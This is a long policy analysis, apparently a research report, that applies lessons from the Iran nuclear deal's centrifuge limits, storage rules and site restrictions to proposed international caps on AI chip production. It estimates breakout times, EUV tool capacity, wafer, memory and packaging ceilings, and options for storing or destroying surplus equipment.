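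$$\min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{M}{m}\right),$$

where $d$ and $m$ are the amounts each accelerator needs. An H100 has 80 GB, so 80 million GB in storage would be enough for a million of them. A limit on complete sets would let a country hoard dies and buy the memory later. Separate limits on dies and memory would be safer.

If a wafer takes three months to become a chip, fabs working at the late-2025 rate hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in half-finished wafers at any time. The formula already counts these as the first three months of production, so including them in the stock would count them twice.

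The nearest equivalent to the Iran deal's exempt reactor fuel would be a permanently disabled chip, while a chip that is only switched off is more like a centrifuge in storage.

Current estimates of the stock are too rough for such a limit. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Even a 10% error in the world total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the threshold in the first case. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' records should produce better estimates than outside researchers who work from revenue and press reports, but the limit would require much better ones.

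### How much warning is enough?

In September 2026, an advocate of pausing AI development proposed a limit modeled on the Iran deal but based on the abilities of AI models. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one. The proposal defines a model as dangerous if it can improve AI without human help or enable biological attacks on people.

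Planning for three years of warning leaves a margin for error. The proposal's goal is to be confident of at least one year, which slow institutions need in order to react, though it acknowledges that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. AI progress is hard to predict because each model helps researchers build the next. If the estimated warning time turns out to be three times too long, a three-year plan would still provide the one year needed, while a one-year plan would provide only four months.

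This part of the argument overstates the contrast with uranium by treating enrichment as equally hard throughout. As the separative-work figures showed, enrichment also gets easier toward the end. Engineers can calculate exactly how much easier it gets, but nobody can do that for AI, and that alone is a good reason for a wider margin.

The permitted level would also change. If someone leaked a training method that was 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order the strongest permitted model deleted and fall back on a weaker one. If someone released a powerful model for anyone to download, the authority would reduce the number of chips that any organization could hold. Chips and models are partly interchangeable, much as centrifuges and uranium were in the Iran deal. If the permitted model were weaker, organizations might be able to hold twice as many chips with the same warning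 time.

Two to three years would be hard to achieve on the author's estimates. The author thinks AI is one to two years from improving itself without human help, and that downloadable models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Deleting the private models would gain at most six to eight months, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The total would be 18 to 32 months at the current pace of AI progress. To be sure of two years, governments would also have to slow that progress, and limiting chips is one of the few ways to do so.

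In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes that some AI breakouts could plausibly take hours, minutes or even seconds, if they require only a specific change. He also worries that inspectors might not notice if a company disabled a safety feature that was slowing its automated AI research. He adds that the most dangerous activities may take months or more, but that nobody knows yet.

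A fab cap would do nothing about a breakout that fast, because even without a cap, the world's fabs made only about 2,000 H100-equivalents an hour in late 2025. But a quick change to a system is dangerous only if the system is already nearly dangerous. Brundage's objection is therefore strong against relying on chip counts but weaker against the September proposal, which would keep permitted models years away from being dangerous.

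### The missing threshold

The uranium calculation started from a known quantity, about 25 kg of uranium-235, but there is no such figure for AI. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set their limit low. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training runs above a stated size, with limits that vary a thousandfold, from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ total operations.

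These limits apply to a training run, so comparing them with a stock of chips requires an assumption about time. The number of H100s needed is

$$N = \frac{\text{operations}}{r \times u \times \tau},$$

where $r$ is the H100's peak speed of about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and $\tau$ is the length of the run in seconds. At half the peak speed, a 100-day run at the lowest limit takes about 120 H100s, and one at the highest takes about 120,000.

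Both numbers are far below the million H100-equivalents that might remain unaccounted for. So by the standards of all these proposals, the world is in the second case, and a fab cap alone would provide no warning. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the unaccounted-for chips probably have many owners. A single violator would have to collect 120,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of about that size would be hard, but not impossible, to hide.

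Governments would have to choose the missing number without knowing whether it was right. A cap could protect against a bad choice only if it were set much lower than the formula requires.

### A threshold that falls

The amount of material needed for a bomb stays much the same, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for AI. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations required for a given ability falls to a third every year. If the threshold in the first case fell at that rate, the million uncontrolled H100-equivalents would be enough after about six months, even if the world made no more chips. Counting new chips as well, the cap meant to give a year's warning would give a little under four months.

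Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance like that would lower the threshold from 1.74 million to about 240,000 at once. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as chips. A fab cap would help a little, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used more of its research computing for research and experiments than for final training runs. But a cap wouldn't take away the chips researchers already have, and it wouldn't affect methods already published.

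Unlike a stockpile of enriched uranium, which doesn't help anyone design a better centrifuge, permitted chips can run AI models that help develop their successors. A fab cap slows this process by limiting how many chips the models can run on, but it doesn't control how existing chips are used. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. A company in that position could roughly double its research computing by cutting off its users, without buying new chips.

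## How would ceilings on lithography tools and wafer starts be set?

Fab managers schedule machines and wafers, so governments would have to restate a limit of 62,000 H100-equivalents a month in units they could count. They could use lithography tools, tools weighted by performance, wafers started at particular process nodes, or finished accelerators. Each unit leaves a different way around the limit, and limits set in some of them would harm the phone industry far more than AI.

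### Counting machines

The Iran deal's limit of 5,060 centrifuges worked because all were IR-1s in fixed cascades, with an agreed way of measuring their performance. Under the annex that EEAS publishes, Iran could replace a broken IR-1 only with another IR-1. Paragraph 54 called for an agreed template describing all eight centrifuge models, which would have made it harder for Iran to install a better machine and call it an IR-1.

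A count of EUV tools would need similar protection. In April 2026 ASML (2026) announced that it had raised the output of one EUV model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, and it said on its investor call that month that every owner could have the upgrade immediately. A chipmaker that upgrades 22 machines gains the output of one more without adding to the count. Finance chief Roger Dassen said in ASML's July 2026 results video that much of the upgrade business is software. An inspector walking through the fab might therefore see nothing new.

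ASML's next model, the NXE:3800F, should process 260 wafers an hour, and the company expects to reach 330 by 2031. A chipmaker that replaced its 230-wafer machines one for one with 330-wafer machines could process 43% more wafers an hour without exceeding a limit on the number of machines. A rule like the one in the Iran deal, which allowed replacement only by the same model, would prevent this only if it also covered upgrades to installed machines.

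The number of machines is rising quickly too. ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet called that an increase of more than 50%, according to Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), but 65 is only about 35% more than 48. The 48 therefore probably includes some High NA machines, a newer type of EUV tool that prints finer patterns, while the 65 does not. In its July 2026 results statement, ASML said it planned to add 30% more EUV capacity in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028, which would mean about 85 machines and then 110. In October the company acknowledged that even this would not fully meet demand, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

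Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools and would have about 700 by the end of the decade. A freeze at today's number would keep the total to less than half of his forecast.

A ceiling on lithography tools would not stop a chipmaker from switching a permitted tool from phone processors to AI processors. The tools also make memory for ordinary computers. According to ASML's July 2026 investor call, memory makers accounted for 49% of its system sales, which include both EUV and older machines, in the second quarter of 2026. A ceiling on tools would make phones and computers more expensive, while companies could still make more AI chips by making fewer chips for those devices.

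### Weighting tools by performance

Weighting each lithography tool by its output would make upgrades count toward the limit. The natural unit of output is an exposure, meaning one pass of one wafer through a tool. Live in the Future, a technology site, argues for counting "wafer-layers" instead of wafers because an advanced wafer goes through an EUV tool many times. Exposures would measure a tool's capacity somewhat as separative work units measure a centrifuge's.

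The comparison is less exact than for uranium, because an exposure on one tool can do more than an exposure on another. Chipmakers reported at a 2026 conference that a single High NA exposure could replace three ordinary EUV ones. A limit on the number of exposures would give them a reason to buy High NA machines and print more chips within the same allowance. Intel already uses High NA in production, and Samsung plans to do so from 2028. The limit would have to weight each tool by the number of finished layers it can print.

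Negotiators would also have to choose whether to base a ceiling on a tool's specified throughput or on its throughput in an ordinary fab. ASML specifies 230 wafers an hour for a current model, whereas Patel uses about 75 for a typical tool. Some of that threefold gap comes from older machines, and some from layers that need more light and so take longer to expose. Estimates of the IR-1 centrifuge's output had also varied, by a factor of two.

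For breakout purposes, the safer rating is the highest rate a machine can sustain on real chips, since a government racing to build chips would run its tools as hard as it could. Owners would have a reason to make their machines look slow in the test and upgrade them afterwards. They could also redesign a chip to need fewer exposures. Even a perfect weighting would not distinguish an AI processor from a phone processor.

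### From one tool to a number of accelerators

To set a ceiling on tools, governments would need to know how many accelerators one tool can support. None of the proposals for a production cap calculates this, but a rough estimate is possible. If $A$ is the number of accelerators per EUV tool per year, then

$$A = \frac{8760\,h\,u}{n\left(\dfrac{e}{D\,y} + m\right)}.$$

The numerator is the tool's exposures in a year, which equal 8,760 hours multiplied by wafers per hour $h$ and the share of time the tool is running $u$. The denominator is the number of exposures each accelerator needs. A processor wafer takes $e$ EUV exposures and holds $D$ dies, of which a share $y$ work. Each accelerator uses $n$ dies, and each die needs another $m$ exposures for its memory and supporting chips.

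Patel estimates several of the inputs: throughput of 75 wafers an hour, 90% uptime and 20 EUV exposures for a 3-nanometer wafer. By his figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 1.1 million exposures on 3-nanometer wafers and about 2 million in total. Memory and other parts therefore need about 0.8 exposures for every exposure on the main processor wafers.

The remaining inputs are less certain. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size a lithography tool can print. The 70% yield is an assumption, because chipmakers rarely publish yields. The figure of two dies per accelerator matches Nvidia's Blackwell.

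With these values, a tool makes 591,000 exposures a year. Each die needs 0.48 exposures for its own wafer and 0.39 for everything else, so an accelerator with two dies needs 1.73. One EUV tool can therefore support about 340,000 accelerators a year. The table shows how this result changes when one input changes at a time.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Accelerators per tool per year |
|---|---|---|---|
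| Wafers per hour | 75 | 75 to 230 | 340,000 to 1,050,000 |
| Uptime | 90% | 80% to 95% | 300,000 to 360,000 |
| EUV exposures per processor wafer | 20 | 25 to 10 | 300,000 to 470,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 50 to 70 | 310,000 to 370,000 |
| Yield | 70% | 50% to 90% | 280,000 to 390,000 |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | 4 to 1 | 170,000 to 680,000 |

With two dies per accelerator and every other input at its worst or best value, the estimate ranges from 190,000 to 1.75 million accelerators, a factor of nine. Most of that range comes from throughput, which is also the input governments could most easily settle by measuring it. The number of dies per accelerator greatly changes the count but not the total computing power, which is a reason not to count all accelerators as equal.

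Google's TPUv7, also a 3-nanometer chip, is worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so one EUV tool supports about 785,000 H100-equivalents a year. The 62,000 a month that would have given a year's warning in the earlier example is 744,000 a year, slightly less than one tool supports. The whole fleet of 250 to 300 tools could make about 18 million H100-equivalents a month, 12 times the late-2025 rate, if it printed only AI chips and their memory and the rest of the supply chain kept up.

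Actual production gives a rough check on these figures. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000. The world's stock of AI chips grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, or about 33 per wafer. The 48 per wafer implied by the calculation above is therefore probably somewhat too high, but not by enough to change the conclusion that a ceiling at the current number of EUV tools would leave room for a very large increase in AI chips.

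### Chips made without EUV

China has no EUV tools because the Dutch government has barred their export there since 2019, but Chinese companies still make AI chips. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describe how they do it in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026). The chipmaker SMIC uses immersion DUV tools, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features. It exposes each critical layer two, three or four times to make up for the lack of EUV. SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips made this way in 2022.

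The method is expensive. The report puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometer process at 40 to 50% above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. But immersion tools are fast. The models China buys process 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At two to four exposures per layer, that is about 70 to 165 critical layers an hour, compared with 230 for ASML's current EUV model. Going by specifications alone, an immersion tool is worth between a third and two-thirds of an EUV tool for the layers it can print, so a count that gave it a weight of zero would be badly wrong.

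Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable immersion machines in 2024, which could in theory sustain up to several million 7-nanometer wafers. Each machine could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, and each wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps, so 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year if they printed every layer. The total would be higher if older machines printed the less demanding layers, and lower if the machines ran at realistic speeds.

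Even so, China already has several hundred of these tools, far more than its AI chips require. The report cites a Huawei target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. At 60 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, that takes about 133,000 wafers. Five to seven immersion tools could print that many wafers at full specified speed, or perhaps 20 tools at a third of that speed.

These figures cast doubt on the report's emphasis on fleet size. If a few dozen tools are enough, then low yields, other equipment or a shortage of memory must be limiting Huawei's output. Ending sales of new DUV machines would do little to reduce that output soon, although it could limit growth in later years. A numerical ceiling low enough to restrict AI chips would close most of China's other advanced fabs first. Sterling and Vifflin of Reuters noted in July 2026 that Chinese companies use these tools to make chips for power grids,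 computers and phones as well as AI.

An EUV-only ceiling would also encourage chipmakers elsewhere to go back to DUV. Memory makers are replacing several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure because it costs less, but they could switch back if EUV tools became scarce. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV total.

A tool ceiling would therefore have to include immersion DUV and define machines by what they can do. Fedasiuk and Torres propose export controls based on measurable features such as wavelength, aperture and overlay accuracy, which is how precisely a tool lines up one layer with the next. They note that SMIC has reportedly tested a tool designed for 28-nanometer chips on 7-nanometer production. A template like the one in paragraph 54 could use the same features.

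### Wafer starts at named nodes

A limit on wafer starts would count the wafers a fab begins processing instead of its tools, so faster tools would not help a company exceed it. Current output has been estimated for the nodes that matter most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components divides TSMC's revenue at each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up for other manufacturers. For the last quarter of 2025, it gives 445,000 wafers at 3 nanometers and 640,000 at 5 nanometers worldwide, or about 360,000 a month for the two combined. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's 3-nanometer output that quarter at 385,000 wafers, close to Epoch's estimate of 400,000 for TSMC. These figures are for finished wafers, and starts would have been somewhat higher because the industry was growing.

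The main difficulty is that AI uses only a small share of those wafers. If governments froze 3- and 5-nanometer production at its 2025 level, AI designers could increase their wafer supply about eightfold by displacing all other buyers. Even if governments cut production in half, AI designers could still quadruple their supply. Chipmakers would have good reason to shift production from phone chips to AI chips, because TSMC earns a higher margin on AI chips.

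Patel doubts that much more phone and PC capacity can shift to AI, because Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer. That is hard to reconcile with the 12% figure, even allowing for growth since 2025. He may be right that TSMC wouldn't choose to shift much more on commercial grounds, since it prefers steadier customers, but a government in a hurry could order it to.

Setting ceilings for particular nodes would make the effects harder to predict. Apple used most of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity in 2025, but is now moving to 2 nanometers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes how AI accelerators are taking its place, along with the accompanying server processors and networking chips. Nvidia could have more than 70% of that capacity by 2027, according to Patel's figures. A 3-nanometer ceiling that would mainly have limited iPhones in 2025 would therefore mainly limit AI chips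 in 2027.

A company could also escape the ceiling by moving to a node that the agreement didn't name. Existing names can be ambiguous too. Epoch, for example, counts TSMC's "4-nanometer" wafers as part of its 5-nanometer family. New plants would add to the problem. *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), an industry supplier's list of fab projects, shows TSMC starting 3-nanometer production in Arizona in 2026 and 2-nanometer production there in 2027. A ceiling on "7 nanometers and below" would cover this production and most of China's AI chips, but also nearly every modern phone processor.

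Governments could avoid much of this by limiting only wafers intended for AI accelerators. Inspectors would then need to know what is on each wafer, and companies would have an incentive to describe their accelerators as graphics or networking chips.

### Finished accelerators

A ceiling on finished accelerators limits AI computing power most directly and does not restrict phone chips. Both existing proposals take roughly this approach, although it leaves idle fabrication capacity that could be used for a breakout.

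The choice of unit also affects how chips are designed. Under a limit on the number of accelerators, a four-die product would count the same as a single-die one, so designers would put more dies in each. Counting H100-equivalents removes that incentive but creates a subtler one. Epoch's version of the unit compares peak 8-bit calculation speed, so a designer could build a chip that scored poorly on that measure but was very fast in another number format or had unusually fast memory. The agreement would need a test based on several kinds of calculation, and the parties would have to revise it as designs changed.

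### Would memory or packaging be easier to cap?

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are much more specific to AI than lithography is. Epoch estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025. A ceiling on either would therefore affect almost only AI chips, and AI companies would have little phone production to displace.

But packaging capacity can grow quickly. TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, could handle 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the industry estimates Epoch uses. Epoch expects 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Patel considers packaging far simpler than making chips, which requires fabs that take two to three years to build. A country could probably rebuild a packaging line much sooner. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026)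 reports packaging orders spreading to SPIL, Amkor and Intel, so a limit on TSMC alone would leave some packaging uncapped.

Memory looks like the better target, because only three companies supply nearly all of it and a new memory fab takes years to build. But that advantage is shrinking as Chinese companies expand. *Fab Tracker April 2026* lists a new plant in Wuhan where YMTC plans to devote half of production to high-bandwidth memory in 2027. Its rival CXMT is also expanding.

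High-bandwidth memory also starts out as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 170,000 DRAM wafers, three times the number of 3-nanometer wafers it needs. A ceiling on DRAM wafers would raise the price of every computer. A ceiling on finished stacks of high-bandwidth memory would avoid this, but manufacturers with the stacking equipment could still turn more of their ordinary DRAM into AI memory after a breach, so the agreement should limit that equipment as well. It should also measure stacks by capacity and speed, not by the dollar values Epoch uses, since prices vary from one generation to the next.

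### One limit in five units

The table expresses the same limit in each unit to show how the units differ in practice. The limit is 333,000 H100-equivalents a month, which would give a year's warning if the threshold were 5 million chips and 1 million were already outside anyone's control. The table assumes that packaging and memory needs fall in proportion to production, and it uses the central values from the tool calculation.

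| Unit | Equivalent ceiling | Share of existing capacity or output |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators like the TPUv7 | 145,000 a month | 22% |
| CoWoS packaging | 15,000 wafers a month | 22% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2.5 billion a quarter at late-2025 prices | 22% |
| 3-nanometer wafers | 7,000 a month | 2% of all 3- and 5-nanometer wafers |
| EUV tools | 5 | 2% |

The packaging ceiling is about equal to TSMC's capacity at the end of 2023, and the memory ceiling is close to the whole market in early 2024. These limits would be severe cuts for AI companies but would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. Limiting the world to five EUV tools would end almost all production of advanced phone and computer chips. If the tools ran at ASML's specified speed, the right limit would be two.

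No government is likely to accept that, so the low number would have to apply to accelerators, memory and packaging. A separate ceiling on lithography tools, weighted by performance and set near the current level, could still prevent capacity from growing. But the existing tools could print far more AI processors than the agreement allowed, so the warning time would depend on how quickly a violator could expand its memory and packaging lines.

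## What should happen to tools above the ceiling?

A limit on machines gives little warning if the owner can restart the surplus ones within weeks. The Iran deal left Iran with about 13,000 surplus centrifuges. Iran later restarted some of them, and IAEA inspectors recorded how long it took.

### Hall B

Iran moved most of the surplus centrifuges only a short distance, from one production hall at Natanz to another, Hall B. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) lists about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the stronger IR-2ms from Natanz, plus about 2,000 IR-1s from Fordow. In late 2015 Iran was removing about 147 IR-1s and six IR-2ms a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*.

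Under paragraphs 29, 47 and 48 of the annex that EEAS publishes, Iran had to store centrifuges in Hall B, along with gas pipework, valves, pressure sensors and the frequency inverters that drive the motors. At Fordow, it also had to remove and store cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without this equipment, so removing it added to the work of rebuilding. Paragraph 70 allowed the IAEA to monitor everything in storage continuously for 15 years.

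Iran could take a stored IR-1 centrifuge out of Hall B only to replace one that had failed, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could make new IR-1s only if the number in storage fell to 500, and then no faster than machines were failing.

That never happened while inspectors had full access, because the stock was far too large. Iran withdrew 96 IR-1s as replacements in the quarter covered by the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) and 97 in the quarter covered by the agency's February 2021 report. At that rate, 12,000 machines would take about 30 years to fall to 500. Ten years of replacements plus the reserve would have required about 4,400, so nearly two-thirds of the stored IR-1s were surplus. Iran needed almost none of the IR-2ms as spares, since the deal allowed no IR-2m cascades and only mechanical tests on one or two machines.

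Paragraph 41 set stricter terms for one research cascade. Iran removed the rotors (the spinning tubes inside the centrifuges), injected epoxy resin into the pipes and took out the electrical systems. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that the cascade no longer worked.

### Store or destroy?

Critics wanted Iran to destroy its surplus centrifuges. JINSA's *Necessary Safeguards for a Final Deal with Iran*, written before the parties finished the text, called for permanent destruction because storing the machines would make it easier for Iran to rebuild and give inspectors more to monitor. If the machines were not destroyed, JINSA wanted them stored at a remote site under IAEA control. The physicist David Albright, quoted in The Tower, similarly argued that Iran could reinstall its surplus and cut breakout time to far less than a year.

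Iran had publicly refused to destroy its centrifuges, and the final deal required it to store them instead. Iran could reinstall them if the other parties broke their promises, which probably made the deal easier to accept. After the United States left the deal, Iran reinstalled centrifuges from storage.

The critics had a stronger case for destroying the IR-2ms than the IR-1s. Destroying the IR-1s that Iran needed as spares would have forced it to keep a centrifuge factory running. The IR-2ms had almost no permitted use, and JINSA rates each as equal to 4.1 IR-1s. Destroying only the IR-2ms would have prevented almost nothing that the deal allowed Iran to do, though Iran might still have refused.

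### How fast the machines came back

Iran treated its surplus machines in three different ways, and the return times differ accordingly.

| Machines | Treatment under the deal | Return to enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow | Left installed | First machines enriching 3 days after uranium arrived in November 2019; all in use within 11 weeks |
| 164 IR-4s and 164 IR-2ms | Stored in Hall B | Enriching about two months after Iran announced the step in September 2019 |
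| 870 more IR-2ms | Probably stored in Hall B | First cascade enriching after two months; all installed after four and a half |
| Research cascade | Disabled with epoxy | 59 newer machines enriching in its place within a year of Iran's announcement |

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran* warned against leaving surplus centrifuges installed but idle, and the Fordow machines support that warning.

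The first machines to leave storage went to the pilot plant at Natanz. The IAEA (2019) reported a letter in which Iran said it would first reinstall the piping, so removing the pipes had caused some delay. By mid-November, the US think tank FDD (2019) had reported that both cascades were in place and Iran was collecting enriched uranium at the plant.

The larger return began on 2 December 2020, when Iran told the IAEA (2020) that it would install three more IR-2m cascades in the main plant. In February it added two more. By 21 April 2021 the IAEA (2021) found all five installed, alongside one that Iran had moved from the pilot plant. The inspectors did not report where the 870 machines in the five new cascades came from, but the total of 1,044 in all six closely matches the number that had gone into storage, and the IAEA's December notice cites the storage rule.

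Iran installed these machines at about six a day, the rate at which it had removed IR-2ms in 2015. By JINSA's rating, all 1,044 had the combined capacity of about 4,300 IR-1s, or 85% of the permitted plant's total capacity. They evidently still worked after five years in storage, since the IAEA's September 2021 report shows five of the six cascades enriching uranium.

Iran left the weaker machines for later. In April 2021 it announced that it would install another 1,024 IR-1s, but it had not begun by late August. Salehi's claim that Iran could reinstall everything in 45 days would have required installing about 290 machines a day, nearly twice the rate at which it had removed them. Iran was applying pressure rather than racing for a bomb, so its actual pace shows only the minimum it could achieve. Even so, nothing in the record suggests that 45 days was realistic.

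Iran later reused the space where epoxy had destroyed the disabled cascade's centrifuges. In June 2020, it told the IAEA that it would remove the ruined casings and pipes. By May 2021, according to the IAEA's report of that month, IR-5s and IR-6s in the same line were helping to make 60% enriched uranium.

Storage failed because inspectors lost the ability to monitor it, not because of secret theft. In February 2021, the IAEA reported that all stored equipment was still under continuous monitoring. Iran then cut off access to the camera recordings, and from late May inspectors could not confirm that the cameras still worked. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert, later told the Exchange Monitor that nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had in storage.

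### What a month of delay is worth

Neither proposal for a fab cap applies these rules to chipmaking, so the rest of this comparison is an analogy. Suppose the surplus equipment takes $R$ months to return. Until then the violator produces at the permitted rate $p_0$, and afterwards at the full rate $p_1$. With the threshold $C$ and uncontrolled stock $U$ used earlier, breakout time is

$$T = \frac{C-U}{p_1} + R\left(1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right),$$

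as long as the violator has not already reached the threshold when the equipment returns.

With the limit of 333,000 H100-equivalents a month, 4 million still to make and a full rate of 1.5 million a month, the formula becomes $T = 2.7 + 0.78R$. Each month of delay in restarting the surplus tools adds a little over three weeks of warning. If the tools returned in two months, like Iran's first stored cascades, governments would have about four months of warning. They would get the full year only if restarting the tools took a year.

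The formula applies to whichever equipment limits output. Under the ceilings worked out above, that would be memory and packaging lines, 78% of which would fall idle. Most lithography tools would stay in use for other chips. Storing the surplus lithography tools would therefore add little warning unless the surplus memory and packaging equipment was stored too, much as Iran's pipes and inverters were stored in Hall B with its centrifuges.

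### Shutting down a lithography tool

An EUV tool makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and mirrors in a vacuum direct that light to the wafer. The machine is easy to switch off, but keeping it usable afterward is harder because its owner must protect the mirrors from contamination and the precision parts from damp and vibration.

An EUV tool has to be taken apart to be moved. It fills dozens of freight containers, and engineers need months to rebuild it. The first of the newer High NA machines reportedly took about 250 engineers six months to install. The fab then has to requalify the tool by printing test wafers until it aligns each layer as accurately as the tools around it. Six months is a reasonable guess for bringing a tool back from distant storage, though a government in a hurry might do it faster. Immersion DUV tools would probably return to use sooner, since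 chipmakers already buy, move and reinstall used ones.

Governments could also leave the machine in place and remove a part it needs to work. Similarly, the Iran deal called for Iran to build new IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges without rotors for two years.

- **Light source.** Technicians can remove parts of the source without dismantling the whole tool. But fabs replace some of these parts routinely, so a violator might have spares.
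- **Projection optics.** These mirrors are the closest match to a rotor. Only the German company Zeiss makes them for ASML, and taking a set from a working tool would gain a violator nothing. Removing and realigning them is slow, and a mistake could ruin them.
- **Control software.** Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely. A software lock costs little, but an inspector cannot easily see whether it still works, and a government with the machine in its hands would have time to attack it.

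For a long cap, the optics are the best parts to remove from the tools. Their mirrors would have to be stored in another country, because a violator could seize mirrors kept on its own territory along with the tools.

The one-for-one rule would also need to change. Iran's reserve of 500 centrifuges was about a tenth of the number permitted at Natanz. A tenth of a fleet of 300 EUV tools is 30 machines, which could print processors and memory for about 2 million H100-equivalents a month, more than the world made in late 2025. Fabs usually repair a lithography tool by replacing parts, so a reserve of parts would keep production going without a reserve of complete machines. This leaves open who would approve each part.

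### Where to put the surplus

The table uses the formula to compare the options, assuming that all the surplus equipment returns at the same time. The return times are rough assumptions.

| Option | Return time | Warning | Main cost | What inspectors must watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal in place | 2 weeks | 3 months | Idle factory space and upkeep | Every fab, continuously |
| Seal in place, with optics abroad | 3 months | 5 months | Risk of damage to the optics | The fabs and the optics store |
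| Central storage | 6 months | 7 months | Moving the tools and keeping them clean | One site, continuously |
| Return to the maker | A year or more | 12 months | Compensation for owners | Exports from the maker |
| Destruction | A year or more | 12 months | The full value of the tools | The destruction itself, then any new purchases |

Sealing tools in place is the cheapest option and the one chipmakers would prefer, but Fordow shows how little it would delay a violator. Central storage is better only if the violator cannot simply take the tools back. A warehouse in the same country, like Hall B, would add only the time needed to move and rebuild them.

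Returning EUV tools to their maker, ASML, looks attractive, though this was not an option for Iran's centrifuges because Iran had built them itself. The tools would be in the Netherlands, which has no leading-edge fab to put them in, and out of reach of an American or Chinese government that broke the agreement. Owners might accept this more easily than destruction because they could hope to get their machines back. The weakness is that ASML would hold a large stock of working tools and have a commercial reason to sell them.

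Destruction is easiest to verify, but EUV tools cost roughly $200 million each, so destroying 85 of them, about a year's planned output for 2027, would cost about $17 billion. It would also leave law-abiding countries unable to recover quickly if another country cheated. Slow recovery is less of a concern for packaging equipment, which is easier to replace because many companies make it. Returning surplus packaging equipment to one maker would not stop a violator from buying from another, so destroying the surplus would have to be combined with limits on new sales.

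## Should capped production be confined to named fabs?

A cap on machines is easier to check when all the permitted machines are in known places. The IAEA's ordinary rules let a country build an enrichment plant anywhere, as long as it declares it. The Iran deal was stricter and restricted all of Iran's uranium enrichment, including research, to Natanz for 15 years (paragraph 72 of the annex that EEAS publishes).

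Paragraph 31 applied the same idea to equipment. Iran could install centrifuges and related infrastructure only at the locations the deal specified. A single centrifuge in an unlisted building would have been a violation even before it received any uranium, and even if the plant was small or intended only to make reactor fuel. The site rule was due to last five years longer than the limit on the number of centrifuges at Natanz. During those five years, Iran could have added centrifuges, but only in buildings that inspectors could visit daily.

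### Fordow's conversion and reversal

Iran kept a second plant, Fordow, on condition that it stopped using uranium there. Under paragraphs 44 to 51, Iran was to turn Fordow into a research center and use some of its centrifuges to separate stable (nonradioactive) isotopes for medicine. It could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, arranged in six cascades, in one wing and had to clear the other. Iran would convert two of the cascades (348 machines) in partnership with Russia. Two more would stand idle, and two could spin empty until the conversion was complete. Inspectors could visit daily on request. They would also measure the uranium traces left by earlier enrichment to help them recognize new ones.

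Iran cleared Fordow much faster than it converted the site to isotope research. When the deal took effect in January 2016, the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had removed all nuclear material and disconnected the two isotope cascades from the uranium supply. A year later, Iran had also removed the surplus machines and infrastructure, according to *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*. But Iran did not modify its first two centrifuges for this research until August 2016, the IAEA reported, and the Russian company TVEL began work on the two cascades only in 2017. TVEL was still working on them when Iran brought uranium back to Fordow in November 2019.

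Iran said that 696 centrifuges at Fordow would enrich uranium to 4.5% and the other 348 would make isotopes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*. Enrichment began on 9 November, and the IAEA confirmed it in a report two days later. Iran's announcement made the inspectors' job easier, but so did the ban on any uranium at Fordow, because they could establish a violation without weighing a stockpile or testing a centrifuge.

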